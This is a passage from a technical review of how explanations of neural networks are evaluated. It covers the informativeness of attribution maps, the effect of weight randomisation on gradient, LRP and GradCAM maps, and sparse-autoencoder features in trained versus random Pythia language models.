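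*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies whether an explanation of one prediction narrows down what the model could be. It starts from a set F of functions that the model might be, such as all linear functions. Knowing the model's output for an input x₀ narrows F to the functions that give the same output, a set called F_predict. Knowing the explanation as well narrows F_predict to the functions that would also produce the same explanation, a set called F_explain.

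An explanation is informative by their definition if

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

where Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. To compute it, one draws n random inputs and gives each a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. One then finds the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels, and averages this best agreement over all possible draws. Rademacher complexity is a property of the set of possible models, whereas contribution entropy is a property of one map.

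Under this definition, an explanation can be simple and faithful but still uninformative. Günther and colleagues give the example of an "explanation" that only repeats the model's output. It is correct, but it rules out nothing that the output didn't already rule out. An explanation computed without the model, like the output of an edge detector, is also uninformative.

The table gives some of their results. SHAP explains a prediction by averaging each feature's effect over combinations of the other features.

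| Explanation | What the model might be | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any linear function with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| Gradient | Any differentiable function within a small distance of a linear one | No |
| Gradient | Any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1 | No |
| Gradient | Any function whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate | Yes |
| Gradient, with a guarantee that it changes slowly nearby | Any differentiable function with a bounded gradient | Yes |
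| SHAP | Any decision tree, however deep | No |
| SHAP | Any decision tree up to a fixed depth | Yes, if n is large enough |

For linear functions, the output and the gradient at one point determine the whole function. F_explain then contains only one function, which cannot adapt to random labels, so the Rademacher complexity falls to 0.

For differentiable functions in general, the proof shows that knowing the gradient does not make random labels harder to fit. We start with the function in F_predict that best fits the labels. The random inputs almost certainly do not include x₀, so we can draw a small ball around x₀ that contains none of them. Near x₀, we replace the function with the actual model, and we join the two smoothly before the edge of the ball. The new function has the model's output and gradient at x₀ but fits the random labels as well as before.

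This construction requires functions that can change very quickly over a short distance. Such a change can also make the gradient of a nearly linear function uninformative, because a tiny ripple can determine the slope at x₀. Limiting how fast the gradient can change makes it informative, because the gradient at x₀ then restricts what the model can do nearby.

Making an uninformative explanation simpler cannot make it informative. Suppose we trim a gradient map to its largest value. Every function that matches the full map also matches the trimmed one, so the functions that match the trimmed map can fit random labels at least as well as those that match the full map. If the full map is uninformative, the trimmed one must be too. Günther and colleagues report similar results for explanations that give only the largest gradient component.

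The full gradient map is no more informative in these cases, so the result does not favour complex explanations over simple ones either. How informative an explanation is depends on what the reader already knows about the model. Günther and colleagues conclude that developers would have to vouch that the model is simple, or that the explanation is stable around the input, before local explanations could be suitable for audits. A simpler presentation may make an explanation easier to read, but in their view it cannot supply missing information.

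Their definition of "informative" is strict in that a linear model's gradient counts as uninformative if all we know beforehand is that the model is differentiable. It is also lenient, because any reduction in Rademacher complexity counts as informative, however small. Real neural networks form a narrower set than all differentiable functions, and the theorems do not establish how informative explanations of these networks are.

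A critic might also say that someone who wants to know only the slope at x₀ learns it from the gradient. Günther and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that local explanations are meant to explain a single decision. They reply that an explanation method is hard to judge if each explanation stands alone, and that in practice all these methods also examine the model at other inputs.

### Comparing explanations that are equally faithful

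Someone who prefers simple explanations can accept all this and still use complexity to choose between maps that are equally faithful to the model. Scientists do something similar when they prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the observations equally well. If one of the maps is easier to read, that is a good reason to show it to people.

Using complexity only to break ties between equally faithful maps is sensible, but a separate test must first show that the maps are equally faithful. Such tests are hard to trust, which is the usual reason for relying on complexity.

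If the test is imperfect, the tie-breaker can also favour the more misleading map. Suppose a model outputs the largest of 100 features, every feature equals 1, and the baseline is 0. The output stays at 1 until the last feature is removed, whatever the order. A deletion test therefore gives the same score to a uniform map and a map that highlights only the first feature, and so does an insertion test.

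The one-feature map scores better on both contribution entropy and the Gini index. It is adequate for someone who wants one sufficient reason for the output, but it would mislead someone who wants to lower the output, because lowering the first feature has no effect unless the other 99 are lowered too.

Subhash and colleagues describe a proposal by Gilpin and others to judge explanations along the whole curve from maximum faithfulness to minimum complexity. The table applies this approach to the two linear models from the trimming example, measuring complexity by the number of features kept.

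| Features kept | Share of output kept, ramp model | Share of output kept, model with ten large contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 19% | 99% |
| 30 | 51% | 99% |
| 69 | 90% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

A reader could see from these figures that a list of ten features is enough for one model but not for the other. The curve is useful because it shows complexity and faithfulness separately.

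### Measures that consult the model

Another reply is to make the complexity measure depend on the model. eMPRT uses the model only to compute maps for a trained and a randomised network, which is why the disguised edge detector could score well. Effective complexity goes further by counting how many of the top features are needed to keep the model's output roughly the same. Subhash and colleagues see this as a way to limit the loss of faithfulness, because a tolerance sets how far the output may change.

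For the bird classifier, the accurate map had a lower effective complexity than a false one. But for the summing model, this measure cannot distinguish the true, uniform map from the false, one-feature map. That model's output stays above 90 only if 91 features are kept, no matter which, so both maps have an effective complexity of 91. The measure uses only the order of the features, and the false map's error is in the sizes of its attributions.

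A test by Ancona and others, which Subhash and colleagues include in their survey, does check the sizes of the attributions. It requires the attributions of any group of features to add up to the change in output when those features return to the baseline. Removing the first feature lowers the summing model's output by 1. The uniform map passes because it gives that feature an attribution of 1, while the one-feature map fails because it gives it 100. The test identifies the correct map without measuring complexity.

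## Whether randomising a network makes its explanations noisier

eMPRT expects attribution maps to become more complex when a network loses its learned weights. Whether they do depends largely on the attribution method. Random weights turn some methods' maps into noise, but other methods return a copy of the picture, a smooth blur or a blank map.

### Plain gradients

Randomising a network often makes plain gradient maps noisier. Suppose the first layer connects every pixel to every unit, with independent random weights. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the units' effects on the output, each multiplied by the weight connecting that pixel to the unit. Neighbouring pixels have separate weights, so nothing makes their gradients similar, and the map is close to white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the others.

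Convolutional networks slide the same filters over the whole image, so this argument does not apply to them directly. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied a random network with a convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. They proved that with enough filters its gradient map is approximately Gaussian noise, and they argue that the same holds for deeper networks.

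In Adebayo and colleagues' toy network, however, a random filter produced an outline of the edges. The network had a single filter and summed its outputs, so the gradient changed only where the ReLU switched off. In Nie and colleagues' network, each position has its own random output weight, which scrambles the pattern. So even for plain gradients, the result depends on how the upper layers combine the parts of the image.

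### Shattered gradients

In deep networks the gradient can also change abruptly from one input to the next. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, showed this with random ReLU networks that had one input, one output and 200 units in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Nearby inputs had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients resembled white noise.

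To explain this, they treat the gradient as a sum over all the paths from input to output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active, and nothing otherwise. When the weights are random with a mean of zero, the products for different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs are therefore correlated only to the extent that the same paths are active for both.

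Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the units in a layer and that any two inputs have a quarter of the units in common. Half the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so the proportion of shared paths halves with every layer. After L layers the correlation is

1 / 2ᴸ

which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

Skip connections slow this decline because they carry a signal past the ReLUs for every input. In each layer, the two inputs share all of the skipped part and half of the rest, so the correlation falls to (3/4)ᴸ, or 0.056 after ten layers. It falls much more slowly if the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread. The correlation is then roughly proportional to 1/√L. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network scales each layer's own contribution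 down to a tenth, compared with practically zero without skip connections.

The proofs cover fully connected networks, but the group found the same pattern in convolutional networks given CIFAR-10 photographs. The similarities between different images' gradients quickly disappeared as networks without skip connections became deeper, but were still visible at 50 layers in networks with skip connections.

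These correlations compare the gradients of two inputs, not two pixels in one map, so they do not measure how noisy a single map looks. A shallow, fully connected random network has a map of white noise even though its gradient changes slowly from one image to the next. A network could also produce a smooth map for every image even if the maps for different images are unrelated.

Shattering has a more direct effect on SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Averaging brings out any pattern the gradients share. If they are unrelated, the average is only fainter noise, and rescaling it for display restores the contrast. SmoothGrad maps may therefore become clearer for a trained network but stay noisy for a deep random one. However, the copies are more alike than two separate photographs, so their gradients probably stay more correlated than the formula implies.

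### Trained networks have noisy gradients too

The theory of shattered gradients covers only untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, but training does not remove all the noise from gradient maps. Nie and colleagues describe the gradient maps of a trained VGG-16 as very noisy, and Smilkov and colleagues developed SmoothGrad to reduce this kind of noise. Randomising the weights may therefore replace one noisy map with another.

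Histogram entropy can still change in that case, because it depends on the shape of the histogram. For maps of 224 by 224 pixels, the earlier entropy estimates were 3.2 for noise from a Laplace distribution, which has long tails, and 3.9 for Gaussian noise. If a trained network's gradients followed a Laplace distribution and a random network's gradients were Gaussian, the eMPRT score would be 0.22, even though the pixels would be equally disordered in both maps. If both networks' gradients were Gaussian, the score would be 0.

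### A digit on a black background

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the image, so its maps keep part of the image whatever the weights are. For example, a pixel with a value of zero always gets an attribution of zero.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are zero. At least 80 per cent of the attribution values then fall into the same bin. The histogram entropy is highest when the remaining 20 per cent spread evenly over the other 99 bins:

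−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln(0.2 / 99) = 0.18 + 1.24 = 1.42

No choice of weights can raise the entropy above about 1.42, although a map without this restriction could reach 4.61. If the trained network's map has an entropy of 1.0, the highest possible eMPRT score is 0.42 for gradient times input and 3.61 for a plain gradient map.

The other measures have similar limits. In this example, about 157 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image are nonzero. Contribution entropy therefore cannot exceed ln 157, or 5.06, whereas its usual maximum is ln 784, or 6.66. The Gini index cannot fall below 0.8, so the map always counts as sparse.

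For gradient times input, these limits hold only if black pixels enter the network as zeros. Researchers often subtract the average brightness from an image, which makes black pixels negative, and the method can then assign them any attribution. The limits still hold for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, because it multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which is zero for a black pixel however the image is rescaled.

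### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

Guided Backpropagation can reproduce an image from random weights, even though it does not multiply by the image. In the simple network of Nie and colleagues, each patch of the gradient map is a sum of the filters that responded positively to that patch, each multiplied by a random output weight. A random filter that responds positively to a patch tends to resemble it slightly. In the plain gradient, positive and negative output weights cancel these resemblances and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the resemblances add up to an approximate copy of the image.

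This works best with small filters, because a good average then requires fewer of them. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to keep the estimation error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, recovery is much harder because each unit covers the whole image. On a small picture of a cat, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse result than 64 convolutional filters.

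The group also applied the method to VGG-16. With random weights, the map reproduced every fine detail of the cat photograph, while the trained network's map kept only parts of it. When they mixed trained and random layers, more of the background disappeared as more convolutional layers had trained weights, but using trained weights in the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference.

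This fits Yona and Greenfeld's finding that Guided Backpropagation could highlight the right object. Its maps depend on the learned convolutional filters, but in VGG-16 they hardly depend on the final layers, which determine the class. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, its maps for two classes were also much more alike than the plain gradient's.

Full randomisation can therefore change a Guided Backpropagation map from a partial picture of the input photograph into a complete one. A complete photograph usually has more varied values than a few outlines on an empty background, so its histogram entropy may well be higher. This might help explain why Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient under eMPRT. If so, its score rose because the map showed more of the photograph, not because the map became noisier.

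### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Different versions of LRP respond differently to random weights. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf note in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that the basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input in networks built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. Its map is therefore also zero wherever the image is zero.

Another version, the z⁺ rule, passes back only positive contributions. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to their share of its positive input. Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second, while the second unit passes them 40 and 60 per cent.

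| Layers passed | All relevance starts at the first unit | All relevance starts at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% and 0% | 0% and 100% |
| 1 | 70% and 30% | 40% and 60% |
| 2 | 61% and 39% | 52% and 48% |
| 5 | 57.2% and 42.8% | 57.0% and 43.0% |

After five layers, where the relevance started hardly affects the map's pattern. Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of such non-negative steps converge in this way under fairly general conditions. The final layers can then change the map's strength but not its pattern. On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for the same photograph.

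In LRP, giving negative contributions enough weight prevented this convergence, but the resulting maps were rather noisy. The simpler maps, from versions that did converge, lost information about the final layers.

The theorem allows maps to change after full randomisation, because the lowest layers, which have the most influence, change too. But the maps can still resemble the image. If the pixel values are not negative, the z⁺ rule gives each pixel a share proportional to its brightness times the positive part of a random weight. Averaged over many units, the random weights even out, so the map roughly follows the brightness of the image.

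*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a different reading of such maps, in which modified backpropagation methods show the input information used in a decision rather than score each input. If so, a recognisable picture need not be an error even when the weights are random, because random filters can let most of the picture through.

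### Smooth and blank maps from GradCAM

GradCAM produces smooth maps because it enlarges a coarse grid, such as the 7 by 7 grid of the last convolutional layers in ResNet-50. Random weights can change which cells are bright, but they cannot create fine speckle. If the enlargement copies each cell, the map has at most 49 different values and its histogram entropy cannot exceed ln 49, or 3.89. Interpolating between the cells can raise the entropy, but it adds no information about the network.

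GradCAM can also return a blank map for a random network that still responds to the picture, because it keeps only the positive part of its weighted sum of feature maps. When the last layer's weights come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, any set of weights is as likely as the same set with all the signs reversed, which reverses the sign of the sum everywhere. A sum that is positive across the whole image is therefore as likely as one that is negative across the whole image, and the negative one gives a blank map.

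If the feature maps of a random network all have nearly the same shape, their weighted sum usually has the same sign everywhere, and close to half of the GradCAM maps will be blank. Each blank map has a histogram entropy of 0, so the average entropy over many pictures could fall even if the other maps became more complex.

### When only the upper layers are random

Maps can change even less when the lower layers keep their trained weights, as they do for most of the original randomisation test. One reason is that units with large activations tend to keep dominating the layer above, even when its weights are random. Binder and colleagues calculated how often a group of small activations would outweigh a group of large ones. Suppose each large activation is at least K times each small one, and the random weights follow a bell curve around zero. When the large ones make a positive total contribution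 to a unit, the chance that the small ones contribute more is at most

½ − (1/π) arctan(K √(m / s))

where m is the number of large activations and s is the number of small ones. If 10 units have an activation of 10 and 90 units have an activation of 1, the chance is about 9 per cent. The theorem concerns a single unit, but the group also estimated these probabilities from the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that they were generally low.

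In an experiment on VGG-16, the group kept the layers up to layer 12 and randomised all those above, using five different draws. The LRP maps still showed the outlines of a fish, a flagstick and a ball. The surface of a lake and the grass, which had received little relevance before the randomisation, still received little.

In networks with skip connections, part of the signal also bypasses the randomised weights. After randomising one of the last convolutional layers of ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues used LRP to separate the relevance that flowed through the skip connection from the relevance that flowed through the weights. The relevance through the weights changed greatly, but it was the weaker part. The relevance through the skip connection stayed practically the same, so the whole map, like the network's class scores, barely changed.

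Full randomisation removes all the learned features, but the calculation about large activations applies to any values entering a random layer, including pixels. Regions of the image with large values can therefore still dominate the explanation, although the surviving structure comes from the image, not from training.

### Recent experiments with full randomisation

The random quantum models in *HattriQ* produced attribution maps that were scattered across the image. The models were small circuits with six qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) and 12 layers, and the images were digits of 8 by 8 pixels. *HattriQ* used Integrated Gradients with a blank image as the baseline, so pixels with a value of zero could not receive any attribution, and the scatter could cover only the pixels that contained some of the digit.

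The results are quite different for a small vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine them. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, compared maps of 196 patches each before and after full randomisation, using 28 medical images from seven data sets. The model has a built-in map, made from the patch scores it averages to reach its answer. Attention rollout traces attention back through the layers, and RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

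| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| GradCAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |

The last three maps hardly changed by cosine similarity, which compares the overall pattern of values. But their rank correlations were slightly negative, and the overlap of their top patches was close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Angelakis concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values.

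Two unrelated maps can have a high cosine similarity because their shared average outweighs the differences between patches. For example, if both maps have an average value of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, their cosine similarity is 1 / (1 + 0.2²), or about 0.96.

The study gives no complexity scores, but its figures suggest that randomisation barely changed contribution entropy for RISE and attention rollout with gradients. The patches' shares of the total were almost the same before and after, even though the order of the patches had become unrelated to the original. Histogram entropy is harder to predict for such flat maps, because its bins can be scaled to the range of the values, which magnifies tiny differences.

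### How the random weights are drawn

The effect of randomisation can also depend on how the random weights are chosen. Nie and colleagues drew theirs from a truncated bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Binder and colleagues re-initialised layers with a standard scheme that gives each weight a variance of 2/N, where N is the number of inputs to the unit, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. A researcher could also shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their average, spread and extreme values but destroys their arrangement.

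Rescaling all the weights in a ReLU network leaves the pattern of its gradient map unchanged if the network has no biases, but can change it if the network has them. Halving the weights in each of 16 layers makes the signal from the picture about 65,000 times weaker. If the biases keep their trained size, they may determine which ReLUs are on, and the gradient map will be nearly the same for every picture.

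Transformers are sensitive to the scale of their weights because each patch receives a share of attention proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If two scores differ by 0.1, one patch gets about 11 per cent more attention than the other. Each score is a product of two sets of values that both depend on weights, so making those weights ten times larger makes the scores 100 times larger. The difference grows to 10, and one patch gets about 22,000 times as much attention as the other. Random weights can therefore produce flat attention maps when they are small and sparse maps when they are large, even though the network has learned nothing.

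The average weight can also affect how noisy the maps are. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and its weights have an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average contributes 10 to the unit's total, while the random variation typically shifts it by only about 3. Shuffling the weights keeps that average, but most fresh initialisations set it to zero. A shuffled layer may therefore make all its units respond alike and produce smoother maps than a freshly initialised one.

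The scale of the parameters hardly matters for the quantum models in *HattriQ*, because the parameters are angles of rotation and larger angles do not produce larger outputs. For ordinary networks, including language models, researchers can compare the effect of shuffling the trained weights with that of drawing new random ones. If explanations become more complex only with the new weights, the change in the weights' scale or average may explain this better than the loss of what the network had learned.

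## Sparse features in trained and random language models

An attribution map explains one output of a model, but researchers who study language models often want to know which concepts a model represents internally. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that encodes the model's internal activations using only a few of its many units at a time. Researchers usually treat each unit, called a latent, as a candidate feature of the model, such as legal terms or the colour black.

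As with attribution maps, nobody knows the correct list of features, so researchers score SAEs indirectly. They have also adapted the randomisation test by training SAEs on language models with random weights. The random models' features tended to be simpler than those of trained models.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation vector for every token. A single number in the vector often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more features than the vector has numbers. Each feature has its own direction in the space of possible vectors, and only a few features are active at a time.

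An SAE tries to find those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of latent activations, z₁ to zₘ, most of which are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where dⱼ is the direction that the SAE has learned for latent j. Many SAEs also add a constant vector. In the standard version, training reduces

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

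averaged over many tokens. The first term grows with the error of the reconstruction. The second grows with the total activation, which pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. A TopK SAE does without the penalty and simply keeps the k most active latents for each token. If the vector has 512 numbers, the SAE has 64 times as many latents and k is 32, then 32 of 32,768 latents are active on each token, or about one in a thousand.

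### Describing the latents and scoring the descriptions

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers use another language model. They show it the passages on which a latent is most active and ask for a short description of what those passages have in common.

They then test the description on more text. In detection scoring, a language model uses the description to predict which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the model uses the description to predict whether those tokens activate the latent.

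Researchers often summarise the answers as an AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1.

A high score means that the description predicts when the latent is active. It does not show that the language model uses the latent, so it is not a test of faithfulness. It also does not show that the description is useful to people, because a language model both writes and checks the description.

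### Random versions of the Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores can distinguish trained language models from random ones. They later revised their paper and gave it the title *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared five versions:

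- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Freshly initialised:** the model with the weights it had before training began.
- **Re-randomised with new embeddings:** random weights everywhere, drawn from bell curves with the same average and spread as each trained weight matrix.
- **Re-randomised with trained embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its learned embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input.
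- **Control:** the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word gets a different vector every time.

The group trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, with 32 latents active per token. They then took 100 random latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and check descriptions of them.

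Across model sizes and layers, the trained and random models often had similar scores, while the control was near chance. The paper shows average scores only in graphs, but it lists individual scores for 16 randomly chosen latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. Their average AUROC is 0.85 for the trained model, between 0.84 and 0.87 for the three random models, and 0.49 for the control. With so few latents, differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the control clearly scored lower than the rest.

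Latents from the control scored at chance even though it had all the model's trained weights, while latents from untrained networks scored well. The scores therefore depended more on whether each token had a consistent input vector than on whether the network had been trained.

On measures of reconstruction, the random models were also closer to the trained model than to the control, whose activations the SAEs often reconstructed much worse. The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more than the freshly initialised one did, especially in the total latent activation of the larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomising preserved the scale of the trained weights.

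The group checked several other explanations. Training SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results for two of the models, and so did changing the number of latents on Pythia-160M. On Pythia-1B they tried very small SAEs, with only twice as many latents as the activation vector has numbers and four active per token. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their description scores stayed about the same.

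### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the features differed in kind despite their similar scores. A latent active only on the word "vegetables" is easy to describe, and even an untrained network can have one. They therefore measured how many distinct tokens each latent responds to.

To compute this token entropy, one adds up a latent's activation on each distinct token across the passages where the latent is most active. The tokens' shares of the total then go into the formula for contribution entropy, but with base-2 logarithms, so the result is in bits.

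A latent that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. If three quarters of a latent's activation falls on "dog" and one quarter on "cat", its entropy is 0.81 bits.

In the trained models, token entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth, and in the control it was high throughout. Each figure in the table is an average over eight printed latents from Pythia-6.9B. The printed entropies are all below 1, so the group apparently rescaled them.

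| Version | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Freshly initialised | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Re-randomised, new embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In this small sample, the random models' latents have higher description scores in the later layers than the trained model's. Heap and colleagues also noticed that scores for the trained Pythia-6.9B seemed to decline in its later layers. A researcher who judged the models by these scores alone might prefer the random ones.

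Randomising the weights lowered this kind of complexity, whereas under eMPRT it should rise. A change in the scale of the weights does not seem to explain the fall, because entropy was low both in the re-randomised models, which kept the trained scale, and in the freshly initialised model, which did not.

### What low and high entropy mean

Low complexity here is mostly a sign of trivial features. One latent in a re-randomised model activates only on the ampersand, with an entropy of 0 and a perfect score of 1. Another activates only on "vegetables" and scores 0.96.

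High complexity can be a sign of abstraction or noise. In layer 20 of the trained model, one latent activates on pieces of surnames, such as those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie. Its entropy is 0.64 and its score is 0.90. A latent in the control has almost the same entropy, 0.65, but its description is a vague list of articles, prepositions, common words and punctuation, and its score is 0.53.

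So entropy and score together separate the models better than either does alone. Among the printed latents, 7 of the 16 from the trained model have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.7. None of the 48 from random models or the 16 from the control does. These thresholds come from looking at the same latents, so they would need testing on others, but graphs of many more latents from the same model show a similar pattern. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions, while some of the trained model's latents had both high entropy and a high score.

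A latent with high entropy and a poor description may still be meaningful. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents that are active on more than 10 per cent, or even 50 per cent, of all tokens, and argues that they reflect real computations. Some of them track a token's position in the text. Such a latent would respond to many different tokens, and a description of those tokens would predict its activity badly, so on both entropy and description quality it would look like a latent from the control.

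Token entropy is also only a rough measure of how abstract a latent is, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A latent that responds equally to the ten digits has an entropy of 3.3 bits, although "a digit" is a simple concept. A latent that responds to "bank" only in texts about finance has an entropy of 0, although the network must use context to distinguish this meaning of the word from others.

A description can get a high score even when it is wrong. In the model re-randomised with new embeddings, the five printed passages for one latent all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" or the French "parcourez". They are described as "polite expressions of gratitude", yet the description scores 0.95. The scoring model may have been able to answer correctly without the description, because the marks kept falling on the same fragment.

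### Why sparsity could not separate the models

The group decided in advance that the SAEs would explain each activation vector with only 32 latents, so the number was the same for the trained model, the random models and the control. People who value simple explanations might see this sparsity as an advantage of SAEs. But judged by the number of active latents, all the explanations would have been equally simple, even though the control's latents were meaningless.

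How well 32 latents reconstructed the vector could differ between versions. This often distinguished the control from the other versions, but it did not reliably distinguish trained models from random ones.

Sparse, accurate reconstructions can also use the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, matching the data.

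When some features were much more common than others, as researchers expect in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the vectors. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and almost all of those were common ones. The TopK SAE, the kind that Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43 per cent.

When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, a related design that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Because the true features are known here, the result shows that neither the correct degree of sparsity nor a fairly good reconstruction guarantees that an SAE finds them.

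### How a random network can have clear features

The simplest explanation for the random models' results is that a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, even if that embedding is random. Skip connections carry the embedding through the layers, so the activations for every occurrence of "vegetables", for example, probably stay similar, and an SAE can give them their own latent. In the control, each occurrence enters the network as different noise, so the SAE has no shared pattern to find.

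Heap and colleagues considered two more general explanations. The first is that the input already consists of sparse features and a random network preserves them. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of a few features, x = z₁f₁ + … + zₙfₙ, where most of the z values are zero. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wf₁) + … + zₙ(Wfₙ)

The features now have new directions, but the same few are active. ReLUs and other nonlinear steps complicate this, so the proof covers only the matrix multiplication.

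The second explanation is that random networks make their input sparser. To study both explanations, the group generated vectors of 256 numbers from 512 known features, with about five active at a time. For comparison, they also generated Gaussian noise with the same average and spread. They passed both datasets through a small random network and trained SAEs on the inputs and on the outputs.

The SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct input vectors made from sparse features than to reconstruct input noise equally well. The difference was much smaller for the outputs. The random network had apparently given even pure noise a fairly sparse structure. It also made real word vectors easier to reconstruct sparsely.

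These experiments support both explanations, but they used networks much smaller than a language model. The group leaves open which effect is stronger in Pythia.

### When scores do separate trained from random models

Other experiments did find a difference between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite 2023 work by Bricken and others, in which the scores differed between trained and random versions of a one-layer language model. In 2024, Karvonen and others also found a difference using models trained on board games, where researchers know the position of every piece and so have definite facts to look for in the activations. Within the Pythia family, too, the scores differed more clearly between trained and random models when the models were small.

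Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average description score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned, so it is too strong to claim that these scores cannot reveal learning at all. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and the higher token entropy in later layers suggests that SAEs do find more. The study also covers only one family of models and one collection of text.

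### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but left parts of the SAE random. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The first restricted version kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and the second kept the encoder's weights random. The third, which they call soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value was at least 0.8.

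GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE. For each latent, it was then given 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. The soft-frozen version of the BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 on average and the ordinary version scored 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. The group concludes that high scores do not prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

However, the soft-frozen version is not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting value. Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So the restricted decoder can still learn a great deal.

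Description scores also depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Keeping the decoder random affects the scores only indirectly, by influencing how the encoder trains. The version with a random encoder is therefore a more direct test, and its scores did differ, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.90 is small enough that it could be due to chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. The description scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and Chanin calculates that two single runs must differ by about 0.016 to count as different. The 0.02 gap is just above that threshold, but it may still not be a real difference, because Korznikov and colleagues used their own scoring procedure and ran it only once.

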